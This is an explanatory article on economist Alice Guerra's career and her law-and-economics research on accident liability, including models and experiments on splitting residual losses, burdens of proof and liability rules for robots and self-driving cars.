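# Alice Guerra's career and research on accident law and liability for robots

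## Education, academic posts and the economics of accidents

Alice Guerra is an economist at the University of Bologna who works in law and economics, studying how legal rules change what people do. Economists in this field treat a rule about who pays for an accident much as other economists treat a price. They expect people to respond to it, and they ask whether those responses leave society better or worse off.

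Part of Guerra's work concerns accidents with robots, meaning machines that carry out an activity while a human operator keeps only some of the control. Scholars in several countries had argued that the law needed new remedies for such accidents, but Guerra, Parisi and Pi observed in *Liability for robots I* (2022) that nobody had yet produced a general formulation of liability for them. In a companion paper they offered one, under which the manufacturer pays when neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. The University of Bologna's *Alice Guerra* page also lists recent publications on other subjects, including pre-trial bargaining, patents, teenage gambling and the effect of UNESCO heritage status on property values.

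### Training and posts

Guerra completed a master's degree in economics at Bologna in July 2012 and that October started the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, which the universities of Bologna, Hamburg and Rotterdam run jointly. She defended her thesis on 8 December 2015. After a few months as a postdoctoral researcher at Bologna, she moved to another postdoc at Copenhagen Business School in March 2016. She became an assistant professor there in July 2017 on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for individual researchers.

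The grant of a little over €200,000 funded ChEATAX, a project that used experiments to compare tax morale across cultures. Tax morale is people's willingness to pay tax when they might get away with evading it. In spring 2018 Guerra also worked for three months as an outside consultant to the Danish tax agency. The Copenhagen fellowship was formally for tax research, and her accident research in those years largely continued what she had begun as a doctoral student.

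In November 2019 Guerra returned to the University of Bologna as a senior assistant professor at its Rimini campus, and on 22 November 2022 she became associate professor. She reports on her website that since 2023 she has held the national qualification that Italian universities require of a full professor, but in July 2026 the university still listed her as associate professor.

Guerra was managing director of the European Association of Law and Economics from 2018 to January 2024, according to her University of Bologna CV (her own website lists 2016 to 2023). She is an associate editor of the *International Review of Law and Economics* and sits on the editorial board of *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. Her guest editing includes a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Psychology* on how people and AI systems interact.

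### Supervisors and co-authors

Guerra came to the subject through two teachers at Bologna, Francesco Parisi and Emanuela Carbonara. In the acknowledgements to her thesis, *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (2015), Guerra thanks them for introducing her to the economic analysis of law while she was a master's student, and for backing her application to the doctoral programme. Both then supervised the thesis. (Tort law is the law that decides who pays when one person harms another outside a contract.)

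Parisi trained as a lawyer in Rome and at Berkeley, then took a doctorate in economics at George Mason University in 1998. His 2026 CV lists two current chairs, one in law at the University of Minnesota and one in public economics at Bologna. Before the collaboration began, he had been studying what happens when the law divides a loss between two people, neither of whom was careless. He had published on this since 2004 with the economists Vincy Fon and Ram Singh, among others. The first study in Guerra's thesis addresses the same problem. Carbonara, an economist, wrote it with Guerra and Parisi, and the *Journal of Legal Studies* published it in 2016.

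Louis Visscher of Erasmus University Rotterdam was the third supervisor. He had written on tort damages, or how much a liable person should pay, whereas most of Guerra's own work is about who should be liable.

Barbara Luppi joined Guerra and Parisi as a co-author, and they worked on who has to prove negligence and how convincing the evidence must be. Luppi has doctorates in economics from Bologna and the London School of Economics. Her LSE dissertation was on behavioural bias and dealt partly with product liability. According to her CV of August 2026, she is an associate professor at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia.

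Guerra says the robot chapter of her thesis grew out of discussions about automated technologies and liability with Daniel Pi, another doctoral researcher. Pi has a law degree from Minnesota and studied film and television production at New York University. He did his doctoral work at Hamburg and Bologna on a fellowship from Erasmus Mundus, the European scheme that also supported Guerra. He has since taught criminal law, contracts and legal philosophy at American law schools. He joined UNH Franklin Pierce, the law school of the University of New Hampshire, in autumn 2023 and was there in 2026, according to Parisi's CV.

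The thesis consists of four linked studies, each of which makes the textbook model of an accident more realistic in one respect. Three are theoretical and cover who should bear the loss when nobody was careless, whether negligence law still works when a machine drives, and which side should carry the burden of proof. The other is a laboratory experiment that compares the care people take to avoid being hurt with the care they take to avoid hurting someone else.

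### One driver, one pedestrian

The textbook model has only two people, such as a driver and a pedestrian the driver may hit. Each can make an accident less likely in two ways.

Drivers and pedestrians can lower the risk of an accident by being more careful. The driver can slow down and obey the road signs, and the pedestrian can look before stepping out. Economists call how carefully a person acts each time, in ways a court can check, the care level. Drivers and pedestrians can also lower the risk by driving or crossing the road less often, which economists call reducing the activity level. Using American road statistics, Guerra estimates that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has about ten times the yearly accident risk of someone who drives 1,000.

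Courts mostly look at care and ignore activity. A judge can find out how fast a driver was going, but it is harder to establish how many miles the driver covers in a year. Even a judge who knew the mileage would struggle to decide whether it was too high, since that depends on what each trip was worth to the driver. Guerra notes that scholars also use "activity level" as a catch-all for any precaution that a court will not consider. So the boundary between care and activity depends partly on what courts are able and willing to examine, and it could move if they got better information.

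The law sets a level of due care, and anyone who takes less is negligent. The two basic liability rules are negligence and strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a driver who causes an accident pays only if they were negligent. Under strict liability, the driver pays however careful they were.

To see what each rule does, suppose driving carefully costs the driver €3 a trip in lost time and cuts the expected harm to the pedestrian from €10 a trip to €4. Expected harm is the size of the loss times its probability, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a €40,000 injury comes to €4. Careful driving is worthwhile because it prevents €6 of expected harm for €3, and a sensible court will count that care as due care.

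Drivers have a financial reason to be careful under both negligence and strict liability. For example, under the negligence rule, a careless driver can expect to pay €10 a trip in damages, while a careful one spends €3 on care and owes nothing. Under strict liability, the careless driver can still expect to pay €10, while the careful one can expect to pay €7, with €3 going to care and €4 to damages for the accidents that happen anyway.

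Under the negligence rule, a pedestrian who expects drivers to be careful also expects no compensation, and so has good reason to look both ways. Under plain strict liability, the driver pays for the pedestrian's loss even if the pedestrian was careless. Lawyers therefore often add a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless pedestrian loses the claim. William Landes and Richard Posner showed in 1980 that any rule based on fault gives both parties reason to take due care, however it divides the loss when both were careless.

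The remaining €4 is there because accidents can happen even when everyone takes due care. A driver may faint at the wheel, or something may run into the road too late for anyone to brake. The loss from such accidents is called the residual loss, and the duty to bear it is residual liability. The pedestrian bears this loss under a negligence rule, and the driver bears it under strict liability.

The choice of rule does not affect how carefully the driver drives, but it does affect how often. Suppose the driver's first trip of the week is worth €20, the second €12, the third €8 and the fourth €5. A careful trip costs €7, including the pedestrian's expected harm, so only the first three are worth making. Under strict liability the driver bears the full €7 and stops at three. Under the negligence rule a driver who takes the care the law requires is not liable for the harm, so the driver bears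 only €3 per trip and also makes the fourth, which is worth €5 but costs the driver and pedestrian €7 in total.

Switching to strict liability solves this problem but creates the same one for pedestrians. A pedestrian who can count on full compensation has no financial reason to cross less often, even if the contributory negligence defence ensures that they always cross carefully.

Steven Shavell, an American economist of law, proved the general result in 1980. Only the party who bears the residual loss has a legal incentive to limit activity, and so none of the standard liability rules gets both parties' activity levels right. The literature calls this Shavell's activity-level theorem. (A. Mitchell Polinsky drew attention to the distinction between care and activity independently in the same year.)

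A few lines of algebra show why no cleverer division of the loss gets round it. Let the driver make $a$ trips and the pedestrian $b$ crossings, at a cost of care of $x$ per trip and $y$ per crossing, and let expected harm be $abh$, where $h$ is the harm that remains for each combination of a trip and a crossing when both are careful. For society's purposes, the driver should stop when one more trip is worth only

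$$x + bh,$$

and the pedestrian when one more crossing is worth only

$$y + ah.$$

Suppose the law puts a share $s$ of the residual loss on the driver and the rest on the pedestrian. The driver will count $x + s\,bh$ and the pedestrian $y + (1-s)\,ah$. For both to be right, $s$ and $1-s$ would each have to equal one, which is impossible. Any loss that compensation takes off the pedestrian falls on the driver, so the two can never both bear all of it. A fine paid to the state could in principle do better, because the driver would pay in full and the pedestrian would go uncompensated, but that is no longer ordinary tort law.

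The theorem rests on some generous assumptions, including that courts measure care correctly and that money fully compensates the victim. A pedestrian may not feel fully compensated by a payment for a shattered leg, and so has a reason to stay off dangerous roads whatever the liability rule. The incentive problem under strict liability is therefore probably milder for serious injuries than the theorem implies, though the theorem is more accurate for property damage such as a dented car.

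For a long time scholars paid much less attention to the residual loss than to negligence. Guerra suspects they were resigned, seeing little point in studying it if no rule could get activity levels right. She argues that the residual loss matters more the better the law works. When the rules persuade everyone to take due care, the only accidents left are those in which nobody was negligent. Courts then influence how much people drive or walk mainly by deciding who bears those losses. Guerra argues that this decision also affects who invests in safer technology, which is how the argument comes to include robots.

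Under traditional rules, one party bears the whole residual loss. Splitting it would give both the driver and the pedestrian some reason to limit their activity, but less than if either bore the whole loss. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on whose activity is riskier and whose is more valuable, and Guerra, Carbonara and Parisi set out to analyse these cases.

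## Models and experiments on how people behave under liability rules

### Splitting the loss between two careful people

Courts can split losses to influence how much people drive and walk without making them careless, as long as they split a loss only when both people were careful. The usual objection to splitting, which goes back to John Prather Brown's work in 1973, is that people who pay only part of the damage have less reason to be careful. But under this rule, a careless driver still pays for all of it. With an even split of the €4 residual loss in the earlier example, a careful driver expects to pay €5 a trip (€3 for care and €2 in damages), while a careless one still faces the full €10.

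Courts rarely split a loss between an injurer and a victim when neither is at fault. Guerra cites an exception, the 1988 Louisiana case *Howard v. Allstate*, in which a dog bit a mentally disabled child. The owners had taken reasonable precautions and the court could not easily treat the child as at fault, so it held the owners partly liable. As early as 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius saw no obvious reason why an innocent victim or an innocent injurer should bear the whole loss.

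In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) asked when splitting an accident loss between the two sides is better than placing all of it on one. They started from the "cheapest cost avoider" principle of the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the costs of accidents most cheaply. That person can be hard to identify because several factors may matter at once. For example, one person's activity may be riskier while the other's is easier to give up.

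The thesis version of the paper includes a condition for the best split. Let $s$ again be the driver's share of the residual loss, $a$ the number of trips and $b$ the number of crossings. Let $r_a$ be the expected harm that one more trip adds when everyone is careful, and $r_b$ the harm that one more crossing adds. The driver ignores the part of $r_a$ that falls on the pedestrian, so society gains $(1-s)r_a$ whenever the driver gives up the least valuable trip. But a larger share for the driver means a smaller one for the pedestrian, who then crosses more often. At the best split the two effects balance:

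$$(1-s)\,r_a\left|\frac{da}{ds}\right| = s\,r_b\,\frac{db}{ds}.$$

If the two activities are equally risky and both people respond equally to cost, each should bear half the loss. If a trip adds twice as much harm as a crossing, each trip avoided prevents twice as much harm, and the driver also responds twice as strongly because the same share of the loss costs twice as much per trip. In the simplest case, where the two risks add up and the value of each extra trip or crossing falls steadily, the driver should then bear four fifths. If a trip is ten times as risky, the driver's share is about 99%, and a court might as well put the whole loss on the driver.

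Riskiness alone can therefore justify either traditional rule. A company that transports dynamite should pay for explosions even if it took every reasonable precaution, which is roughly what strict liability for ultrahazardous activities requires. An unskilled skier who tries the hardest slope should bear the loss from an accident when nobody was careless.

The value of each activity also matters, because society loses more when people cut back on something useful. Guerra gives the example of ambulance crews, whom Illinois law protects from liability unless their misconduct was wilful and wanton. The example fits the model imperfectly, because the law also protects crews who were ordinarily careless, while the model is about accidents in which everyone was careful.

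The case for splitting the loss is clearest when the more valuable activity is also the riskier one. Suppose a lorry and a car collide in bad weather although both drivers were careful, and only the car is damaged. The lorry's work is more valuable, but it also creates more risk. Under a negligence rule, the lorry driver drives too much because he pays nothing. Under strict liability, the car driver does so because he is fully compensated. If they split the loss, each bears part of it and has a reason to drive less.

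Whether to split the loss also depends on how the two activities combine. Some are more dangerous together than apart, such as children and cyclists using the same trail, or people walking across a shooting range. In such cases it may be better to put the whole loss on one side, so that one of the two stays away. The textbook case of a driver and a pedestrian is partly like this, which counts against splitting the loss there. With some pollutants, though, a large amount of one does more harm than moderate amounts of two, so splitting the loss helps by giving both polluters a reason to pollute less.

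The fourth factor is returns to scale. If each extra trip is worth less than the one before, both people can drop their least valuable trips, so splitting the loss works well. But if a delivery firm's routes become more profitable as its network grows, it may be better to let the firm expand and leave the loss with the other side.

The last factor is attitude to risk. Two ordinary drivers who both fear a large bill can split the loss as mutual insurance. Ordinary insurance can make people less careful, but this kind does not, because a careless driver loses the benefit of the split. If one side is a large company that can easily absorb the loss, the company should bear it. Guerra suggests this helps explain why manufacturers often face strict liability for defective products.

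Judges would have to compare how risky and how valuable two activities are, although the usual reason for ignoring activity levels is that courts cannot judge them well. Guerra accepts this difficulty but sees it as a reason to split the loss, which is a sensible compromise when a court cannot tell who the cheapest cost avoider is. That reply is only partly convincing, because splitting lets victims claim part of the loss even from a careful driver, so courts may have more cases to decide. Guerra acknowledges that higher administrative costs could make it better to place the loss on one side after all.

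### Proving negligence

The models so far assume that the court knows who was careful, but normally the victim has to prove that the injurer was careless. *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022) develops a chapter of Guerra's thesis on what happens when that proof is hard to find. In the running example, if victims fail to prove negligence more than 70% of the time, a careless driver expects to pay less than the €3 that care costs. If the law instead presumes negligence, the driver has to prove care. Even a careful driver who could never prove it would expect to pay only €7 a trip, against €10 for a careless one, so taking care is still cheaper unless gathering the evidence is very expensive. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier had found that the burden of proof doesn't affect care when courts make no mistakes, and Guerra and colleagues show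 that it does when proof can fail. In the thesis, Guerra adds that drivers who have to prove care have a reason to install a black box or GPS recorder. The burden also works like a small tax on driving, which helps because drivers tend to drive too much under a negligence rule.

### Do people take equal care as injurers and as victims?

These models assume that people respond only to what an accident will cost them. If so, an injurer who must always pay and a victim who will never receive compensation should take the same care, since each faces the whole loss. Guerra tested this prediction in her thesis and again with Parisi, and the two experiments produced different results.

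Both used the same game, in which only one person in each pair can take care. That player starts with 140 points and can buy up to six units of care. With no care the chance of an accident is 85%, and each unit lowers it by ten percentage points. An accident costs 80 points, so each unit saves 8 points on average. The first unit costs 5 points, the second 7, the third 9, and so on. A player who wants only to maximise average earnings therefore buys two units, for 12 points.

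For the thesis, Guerra ran the game on paper in early 2015 with 224 economics students at Bologna and at Modena and Reggio Emilia, who received extra marks in a course exam for taking part. The students imagined themselves as drivers. Some could damage another person's car, and the others could have their own car damaged. Each student made one choice under strict liability and one under a rule of no liability, which leaves the victim with the loss. Guerra excluded students who misunderstood the instructions, which left 104 in each role.

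In *Injurers versus Victims* (2022), Guerra and Parisi moved the game to computers at the University of Valencia in 2017–18 and paid one cent per point in cash. Of the 200 students they recruited, 100 made choices and 100 were their passive partners. The active students played ten rounds as injurers under strict liability and ten as victims under no liability, and half of them played as victims first. The table shows the average points players spent on care.

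| Role and rule | Who bears the loss | Predicted | Italy, 2015 | Valencia, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injurer, strict liability | Injurer | 12 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Victim, no liability | Victim | 12 | 27.5 | 17.9 |
| Injurer, no liability | Victim | 0 | 17.0 | not tested |
| Victim, strict liability | Injurer | 0 | 21.1 | not tested |

In Italy, victims who faced the loss spent about a third more than injurers who faced it. Across both rules combined, victims also spent significantly more than injurers (p = 0.011, so a gap this large would be rare if the role made no difference). Research on altruism had suggested to Guerra that people would instead pay more to avoid harming others than to avoid being harmed.

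The Italian students also spent points when they had nothing to gain. Injurers who would never have to pay spent an average of 17 points on care, though about 40% of them bought none. Victims who would get full compensation spent 21. Guerra suggests they may have thought it unfair to make a helpless partner pay, or may not have wanted a damaged car, even with compensation.

In Italy, making injurers liable raised their average spending only from 17.0 to 20.5 points, and the change was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.11). This result fits poorly with the theory, because the economic case for liability depends on injurers taking more care when they have to pay.

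The gap between injurers and victims disappeared in the Valencia experiment, where their averages differed by 0.6 points, well within what chance would produce. Guerra and Parisi concluded that the prediction had "qualified support". They presented the study as the first experimental test of the prediction, but the thesis had already tested it. As late as March 2018, the working paper *Accident Aversion* (Guerra and Parisi 2018) had also reported that victims were more likely than injurers to invest in care. The 2022 article doesn't cite the thesis or the working paper, or explain why the result changed.

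The wording may be part of the reason. The Italian instructions described damage to a car, while the Valencia experiment described a monetary loss and used identical screens for both roles. If victims in Italy were protecting "their" car, that motive would have been much weaker in Valencia. But the Valencia students also played for cash, over many rounds, and learned after each one whether an accident had happened, so the two experiments cannot separate these explanations.

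It is also unclear how strongly the Valencia students felt the difference between the roles. When the researchers checked their understanding, 29 of the 200 gave the wrong answer about who would suffer the loss, and an assistant had to explain it. Guerra and Parisi are unsure whether players in the injurer's role felt they had caused the loss. If the two roles felt much the same, equal spending is less surprising.

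Guerra and Parisi (2024), in *Are Individual Care Investments Affected by Past Accident Experiences?*, reanalysed the Valencia data to test whether past accidents affect how much care people take. An accident in either of the previous two rounds had no significant effect on care. An effect had seemed plausible because people in some tax experiments comply less immediately after an audit.

Changing roles seemed to affect how much injurers spent on care. Those who had played ten rounds as victims spent about 22 points in each of their first two rounds as injurers. Students who began the experiment as injurers spent 19.6 points in the first round and 13.0 in the tenth. The extra care faded, and by the last three rounds the former victims were spending between 14 and 16 points. Victims who had been injurers showed no such change.

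Guerra and Parisi suggest that former victims may have felt more sympathy for their partners. A referee offered another explanation, that they may have forgotten at first that their partners would now get compensation. The evidence for any effect is weak. Over all ten rounds, former victims averaged 19.1 points as injurers, compared with 17.9 for injurers without that experience. The estimate of the effect is statistically significant, but the regression as a whole is not (p = 0.19). Guerra and Parisi call the study preliminary and ask others to repeat it.

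The small stakes make all the Valencia results harder to interpret. A player who bought no care could expect to finish a round with 72 points, against 76 for one who bought the ideal two units. Buying no care therefore cost 4 cents on average, and only two of the twenty rounds counted towards a player's pay. It is therefore not surprising that only about one choice in six was exactly the ideal 12 points. Players may have overspent because they disliked risk, or because they didn't think the best answer was worth working out.

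In the laboratory, researchers can observe how much care people take, which is very hard to do on a road, and can give injurers and victims identical financial incentives. But the worst accident in the Valencia laboratory cost 80 cents, and its probability never fell below 25%. Real drivers face a tiny chance of killing someone, and the experiments cannot show how people weigh that risk or how they behave when compensation is slow and incomplete.

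The experiments also do not test the theory of splitting the residual loss, because players could not choose how often to take part in the risky activity. Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter included that choice in a 1992 experiment. According to Guerra's review, people who bore the residual loss took part less often, as Shavell's theorem predicts. But when players had to choose both how careful to be and how often to take part, neither of the two negligence rules in the experiment worked well.

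### Other experiments

Guerra has also used experiments to study taxation and lawsuits. According to her University of Bologna page, she and the sociologist Brooke Harrington published two online experiments in 2025 on whether anti-immigrant sentiment reduces support for redistribution. In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* published her experiment with Shay Lavie and Enya Turrini on signalling in pretrial bargaining, where one side's behaviour can reveal something that only that side knows, such as the strength of its case.

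## The first model of robot accidents, 2014–2015

### How the subject arose

Guerra began working on robots partway through her doctorate. The Rotterdam Institute of Law and Economics' *RILE Activities Report 2014* still lists her planned thesis title as *Tort Law, Competition and Judicial Turnover*. Pi had joined the programme a year after Guerra. Their discussions led to a paper in which they thank audiences at three meetings in 2014: a doctoral seminar in Rotterdam, the German Law and Economics Association's meeting in Ghent in July, and the European Association of Law and Economics' September conference in Aix-en-Provence, whose theme was globalisation and new technology. The working paper is dated 23 April 2015 and became the basis of chapter 3 of Guerra's thesis.

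In *Tort Law for Robots* (2015), Guerra and Pi asked which liability rule works best when a machine takes over a task from a person and somebody gets hurt. Google and the large carmakers already had prototypes of driverless cars, though only a few American states allowed tests on the road. Guerra cited an estimate that if half of American vehicles drove themselves, there would be about 1.9 million fewer accidents and 9,600 fewer deaths a year. Legal scholars disagreed about whether liability law would hinder the technology. Ryan Calo wanted to exempt robot manufacturers from liability to speed up development, and to have users buy insurance. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor discussed the risk that exempt manufacturers would have less reason to keep making their cars safer. Others thought existing product liability law would be adequate.

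Guerra and Pi said that nobody had yet offered a general theory of robot accidents, and they presented their model as the first attempt to add automation to the standard economic account of accidents. In 2022, Guerra and colleagues wrote that no general theory existed, so they apparently no longer counted the model as one. The 2015 model is narrower than Guerra and Pi suggested, since it deals mainly with negligence and treats the manufacturer and the operator as a single party.

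The model covers accidents that hurt strangers, even if the robot has no defect. Guerra and Pi compared robots to chess programs, which beat the best human players but still misjudge a few rare positions. A driverless car, for example, may not know that teenagers race on a certain street at weekends. This is a design limitation, a failure in a situation the makers did not foresee. Guerra and Pi did not think the law should treat it as a defect in a machine that usually drives better than people do.

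### How the model works

As in the textbook model, an injurer can take care at a cost of $x$, but here the injurer can also spend an amount $a$ on automation. (In the earlier formulas, $a$ stood for the number of trips.) Automation is a durable precaution. The buyer pays for it once, and it keeps working however often the machine runs. The victim, perhaps a pedestrian under a falling drone, can do nothing to prevent the accident.

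Guerra and Pi assume that automation replaces human care and also makes it less useful. A driver's attention does little good in a car that ignores the steering wheel. They combine the two sources of safety into one quantity, effective care:

$$f = \beta(a)\,x + \gamma a.$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is how much a unit of human care achieves. It equals one without automation and falls as automation rises. The number $\gamma$ is the quality of the automation, or how much safety one unit of it provides compared with one unit of unaided human care.

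Let $L$ be the loss if an accident happens and $p(f)$ its probability, which falls as effective care rises. Society wants to keep the total of care, automation and expected harm as low as possible:

$$x + a + p(f)L.$$

For a given level of automation, due care is the $x$ that satisfies

$$1 + \beta(a)\,p'(f)\,L = 0,$$

where $p'(f)$ is the change in the probability of an accident from a little more effective care, and is negative. The operator should add care until the last unit, which costs 1, prevents exactly 1 of expected harm.

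Suppose, using invented numbers, that $L = 100$, $p = 1/(1+f)$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1 - 0.09a^2$. The condition then becomes $1 + f = 10\sqrt{\beta}$. Without automation, effective care should be 9, all supplied by the operator. At $a = 2$, human care is only 64% as effective as before, and effective care should be 7. The machine supplies 4 of that, and the operator must take about 4.7 units of care to supply the other 3. At $a = 3$, the machine alone supplies 6, and human care achieves so little that none is worth taking.

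| Automation | Due care | Chance of an accident | Operator's cost if due care falls with automation | Operator's cost if due care stays at 9 | Total cost to society if due care falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 12.5% | 6.7 | 11 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.3% | 3 | 12 | 17.3 |

### What the law should ask of the operator

The main result is that due care should fall as automation rises. This is because the operator's efforts achieve less and because the machine has already removed part of the risk, leaving less for further care to prevent.

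A standard that ignores automation discourages people from buying it. In the example, an operator who must always take 9 units of care gains nothing from a machine but still pays 2 or 3 for it. Someone considering a driverless car is in this position if a court would find it negligent to look away from the road. They might buy the car and watch the road all the time, which defeats its purpose, or they might not buy it. Guerra and Pi add that some operators may take less care than is legally required and accept liability if the extra care would cost them more than the damages they expect to pay.

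The accident risk in the table goes up. Guerra and Pi describe automation as making accidents less likely, which is true in their model if the operator's care stays the same. But if the law lets the operator relax to the new level of due care, the risk rises until due care reaches zero, and more automation reduces it only after that. This follows from the due-care condition and doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Society may still be better off because people spend less effort on being careful, but the victims of those accidents don't share that benefit.

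When the activity is fully automated, due care is zero, so the operator cannot be negligent. The negligence rule then becomes a rule of no liability, and victims bear the whole loss. An operator who never pays has no financial reason to buy a safer machine. In the example, due care reaches zero at about $a = 2.6$, and an operator would automate no further even though society would gain from more automation. As a partial remedy, Guerra suggests in her thesis conclusion that operators of fully automated machines should have to prove that they were not negligent, which she expects to encourage them to invest in safer devices. That helps only if an operator can still be negligent.

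Opinion among tort scholars has since moved the other way. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) reports growing support for strict liability for all harms caused by AI, though it is sceptical of the trend. Guerra and Pi themselves later proposed, with Parisi, that manufacturers should pay when nobody was negligent.

To apply the tailored standard, a court would have to find out what the machine was doing at the time of the accident. If a self-parking car hits a pedestrian while parking itself, the court should expect less of the driver, but if the driver was steering, the parking system is irrelevant. Due care should also change as the technology improves, and legislators could hardly write a rule for every new version. Guerra and Pi therefore expected judges and juries to decide more cases on what was reasonable, after decades in which statutory traffic rules had settled most car accident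 cases. Guerra concedes that deciding cases this way could be expensive enough to make regulation the better choice. She also notes that people might buy automated products for the lower crash risk and cheaper insurance, without any change in the law.

The result also depends on automation replacing care, but some machines require more care. The legal scholar Mark Grady had drawn this distinction, and his examples included a new dialysis machine that staff must watch closely. Early airliner technology also needed constant monitoring until it could monitor itself. If a half-automated car is like an early airliner, its driver may need to be more alert than before, and the level of due care should rise. Guerra leaves such technologies to future research.

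### Does it matter whether the manufacturer or the operator pays?

Guerra and Pi could treat the manufacturer and the operator as one party because of a preliminary result. Under this result, once the law has set the victim's share of a loss, it makes no difference how the manufacturer and the operator divide the rest.

They compare liability to a sales tax. Suppose a robot costs €1,000 to make and will cause €200 of expected harm to strangers over its lifetime. If the operator is liable, the robot sells for €1,000 and the operator expects to pay another €200 in damages. If the manufacturer is liable, it charges €1,200. The robot costs the buyer €1,200 either way, so the same people buy it and the manufacturer earns the same profit. The incentive to make the robot safer is also the same. If a €50 sensor would prevent €80 of harm, a liable operator would pay extra for it, and a liable manufacturer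 would fit it to save on damages.

Guerra and Pi assume a competitive market, equal information and rational buyers. Competition matters least, because a monopolist's customers also care only about the total they will pay, so a monopolist would adjust its price in the same way.

The assumption that buyers and manufacturers have equal information about the risks matters much more. A buyer who cannot tell a safe robot from a dangerous one will not pay extra for safety, so making the operator liable gives the manufacturer little reason to improve the product. Guerra and Pi acknowledge in a footnote that the division of liability matters when manufacturers know more about the risks than buyers do. Such a gap seems likely for the new and complicated machines they were writing about.

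Guerra and Pi are unsure what happens when buyers are not fully rational. Buyers who fear a large bill are better off if the manufacturer is liable and spreads the cost through the price. Optimistic buyers, who expect to have fewer accidents than other people, would rather be liable themselves than pay for accidents through the price. Guerra and Pi take this preference as a reason to put liability on the operator. That makes sense if the aim is to get more people to buy robots, but buyers who underestimate their own risk will also buy too many robots and spend too little on safety, which is an argument for making the manufacturer liable.

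Guerra and Pi's proof also relies on an assumption they do not list, that the price each buyer pays includes that buyer's own expected accident cost. The manufacturer would therefore have to know how often and how carefully each customer will use the robot. If everyone pays the same price, an operator saves money by being careless and the manufacturer pays for the accidents.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, had already shown that it matters who pays when a product harms a stranger, even in a perfectly competitive market where buyers can see exactly how safe the product is. In their model, users who can afford the damages should be liable, because they will then take proper care, demand safe products and buy the right number. If users cannot afford the damages, it can be better for them to pay what they can and for manufacturers to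 cover the rest.

Even that arrangement can fail when some users cause more harm than others. Suppose that half the robot's buyers will each cause €100 of harm, the other half will each cause €300, and none of them can pay damages. A liable manufacturer has to charge everyone €1,200, which is €100 too much for the safer buyers and €100 too little for the others. If the safer buyers are also more sensitive to price, they are the first to stop buying the robot. Hay and Spier show that society can then be better off if the manufacturer pays nothing.

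The lemma is therefore weakest for partly automated machines, whose operators still have to be careful. With full automation, operators have no precautions to neglect, so one of the objections disappears. Some people would still use their robots more than others, but a manufacturer that could record use might charge by the mile or the hour.

### Limits on use, and when to impose them

Automated machines can record what they do, which is relevant to the old problem that courts ignore activity levels. In the earlier example, a careful trip had to be worth at least €7 to cover €3 of effort on care and €4 of expected harm to others. If a machine drives and causes the same expected harm, the trip only has to be worth €4, because nobody has to make an effort to be careful. But operators who are not liable ignore the €4, so they will send the machine on trips worth almost nothing (leaving aside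 fuel and wear).

A court with access to the machine's records could set a limit on use and count anything above it as negligence. Operators would then stay within the limit to avoid liability, even though they do not bear the residual loss. Guerra and Pi present this as an exception to Shavell's activity-level theorem. The limit should rise as machines improve, because each use then causes less expected harm. But the records would not show what each trip was worth, so a court would still struggle to decide how many trips were excessive.

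Guerra and Pi raise a different objection, that the limit would apply only to the machine. Anyone who kept an ordinary car could drive it as much as they liked, so the limit would work like a tax on automation and discourage people from buying it. They think that while a technology is new, courts should judge only care, not recorded use. They make an exception for equipment that the law requires, since its users cannot go back to doing the job by hand.

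This is why they expect the best rule to change over time. They divide the life of a technology into three stages but leave out the first, the experimental stage before the product goes on sale, because liability law matters little then. In the adoption stage, the machine is at least as safe as a person, and buyers choose between the automated product and the ordinary one. The law should make the safer product attractive, so it should relax due care and set no limit on use. In the refinement stage, nearly everyone has the machine. Few buyers are left to persuade, and a limit on use can no longer drive many people back to the older, more dangerous product.

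Manufacturers and buyers who see the change coming might try to exploit it. Guerra and Pi expected competition and the cost of gathering information to prevent most of this, but they did not model it. They also did not say how a court would know that the refinement stage had begun. The only specific change they proposed for that stage, the limit on use, restrains operators but gives manufacturers no direct reason to make their machines safer.

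## The proposal to make manufacturers pay when nobody was negligent

### What existing law leaves out

Guerra and Pi returned to the manufacturer's incentives with Parisi in two companion papers. Both appeared online in the *Journal of Institutional Economics* in November 2021 and in print in 2022. The first surveys the law, and the second proposes a new rule and models its effects.

Guerra and colleagues' main complaint about existing law is about design limitations. Suppose a self-driving car skids and hits a pedestrian because its software had no information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery. The person inside may have done nothing wrong, and Guerra and colleagues think a court could not treat the missing information as a defect under product liability law. The pedestrian would then get no compensation. The manufacturer could prevent some of these accidents, for example by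 having its cars share data about dangerous roads, but this would not save it any money in damages because it owes none for them.

Aviation has a much longer history of automation. The first autopilot, a gyroscope that kept the wings level, dates from 1909. American courts decided fairly early that the airline pays when an autopilot causes an accident, as in *Nelson v. American Airlines* in 1968. Manufacturers protected themselves with disclaimers and warnings, and fought claims instead of settling. Airlines still pay today, but for different legal reasons. An autopilot that meets federal safety requirements is unlikely to pose a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and pilots have a duty to monitor it and take over if necessary.

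Guerra and colleagues saw reasonable arguments for and against applying product liability to self-driving cars. The driving software is part of the car, which supports product liability. But cruise control and anti-lock brakes also took over some of the driver's work, and drivers remained liable. Under a Tennessee statute, courts are to apply product liability law, common law or any other applicable law, which leaves the choice open.

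Some commentators don't think the law needs fixing. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls the belief that AI makes existing liability rules inadequate "technological exceptionalism". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, considers existing law sufficient for most AI disputes, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. These views don't really address Guerra and colleagues' concern about incentives. A court can easily resolve the slippery-road case by leaving the loss with the pedestrian, but the manufacturer then has little reason to prevent the next accident.

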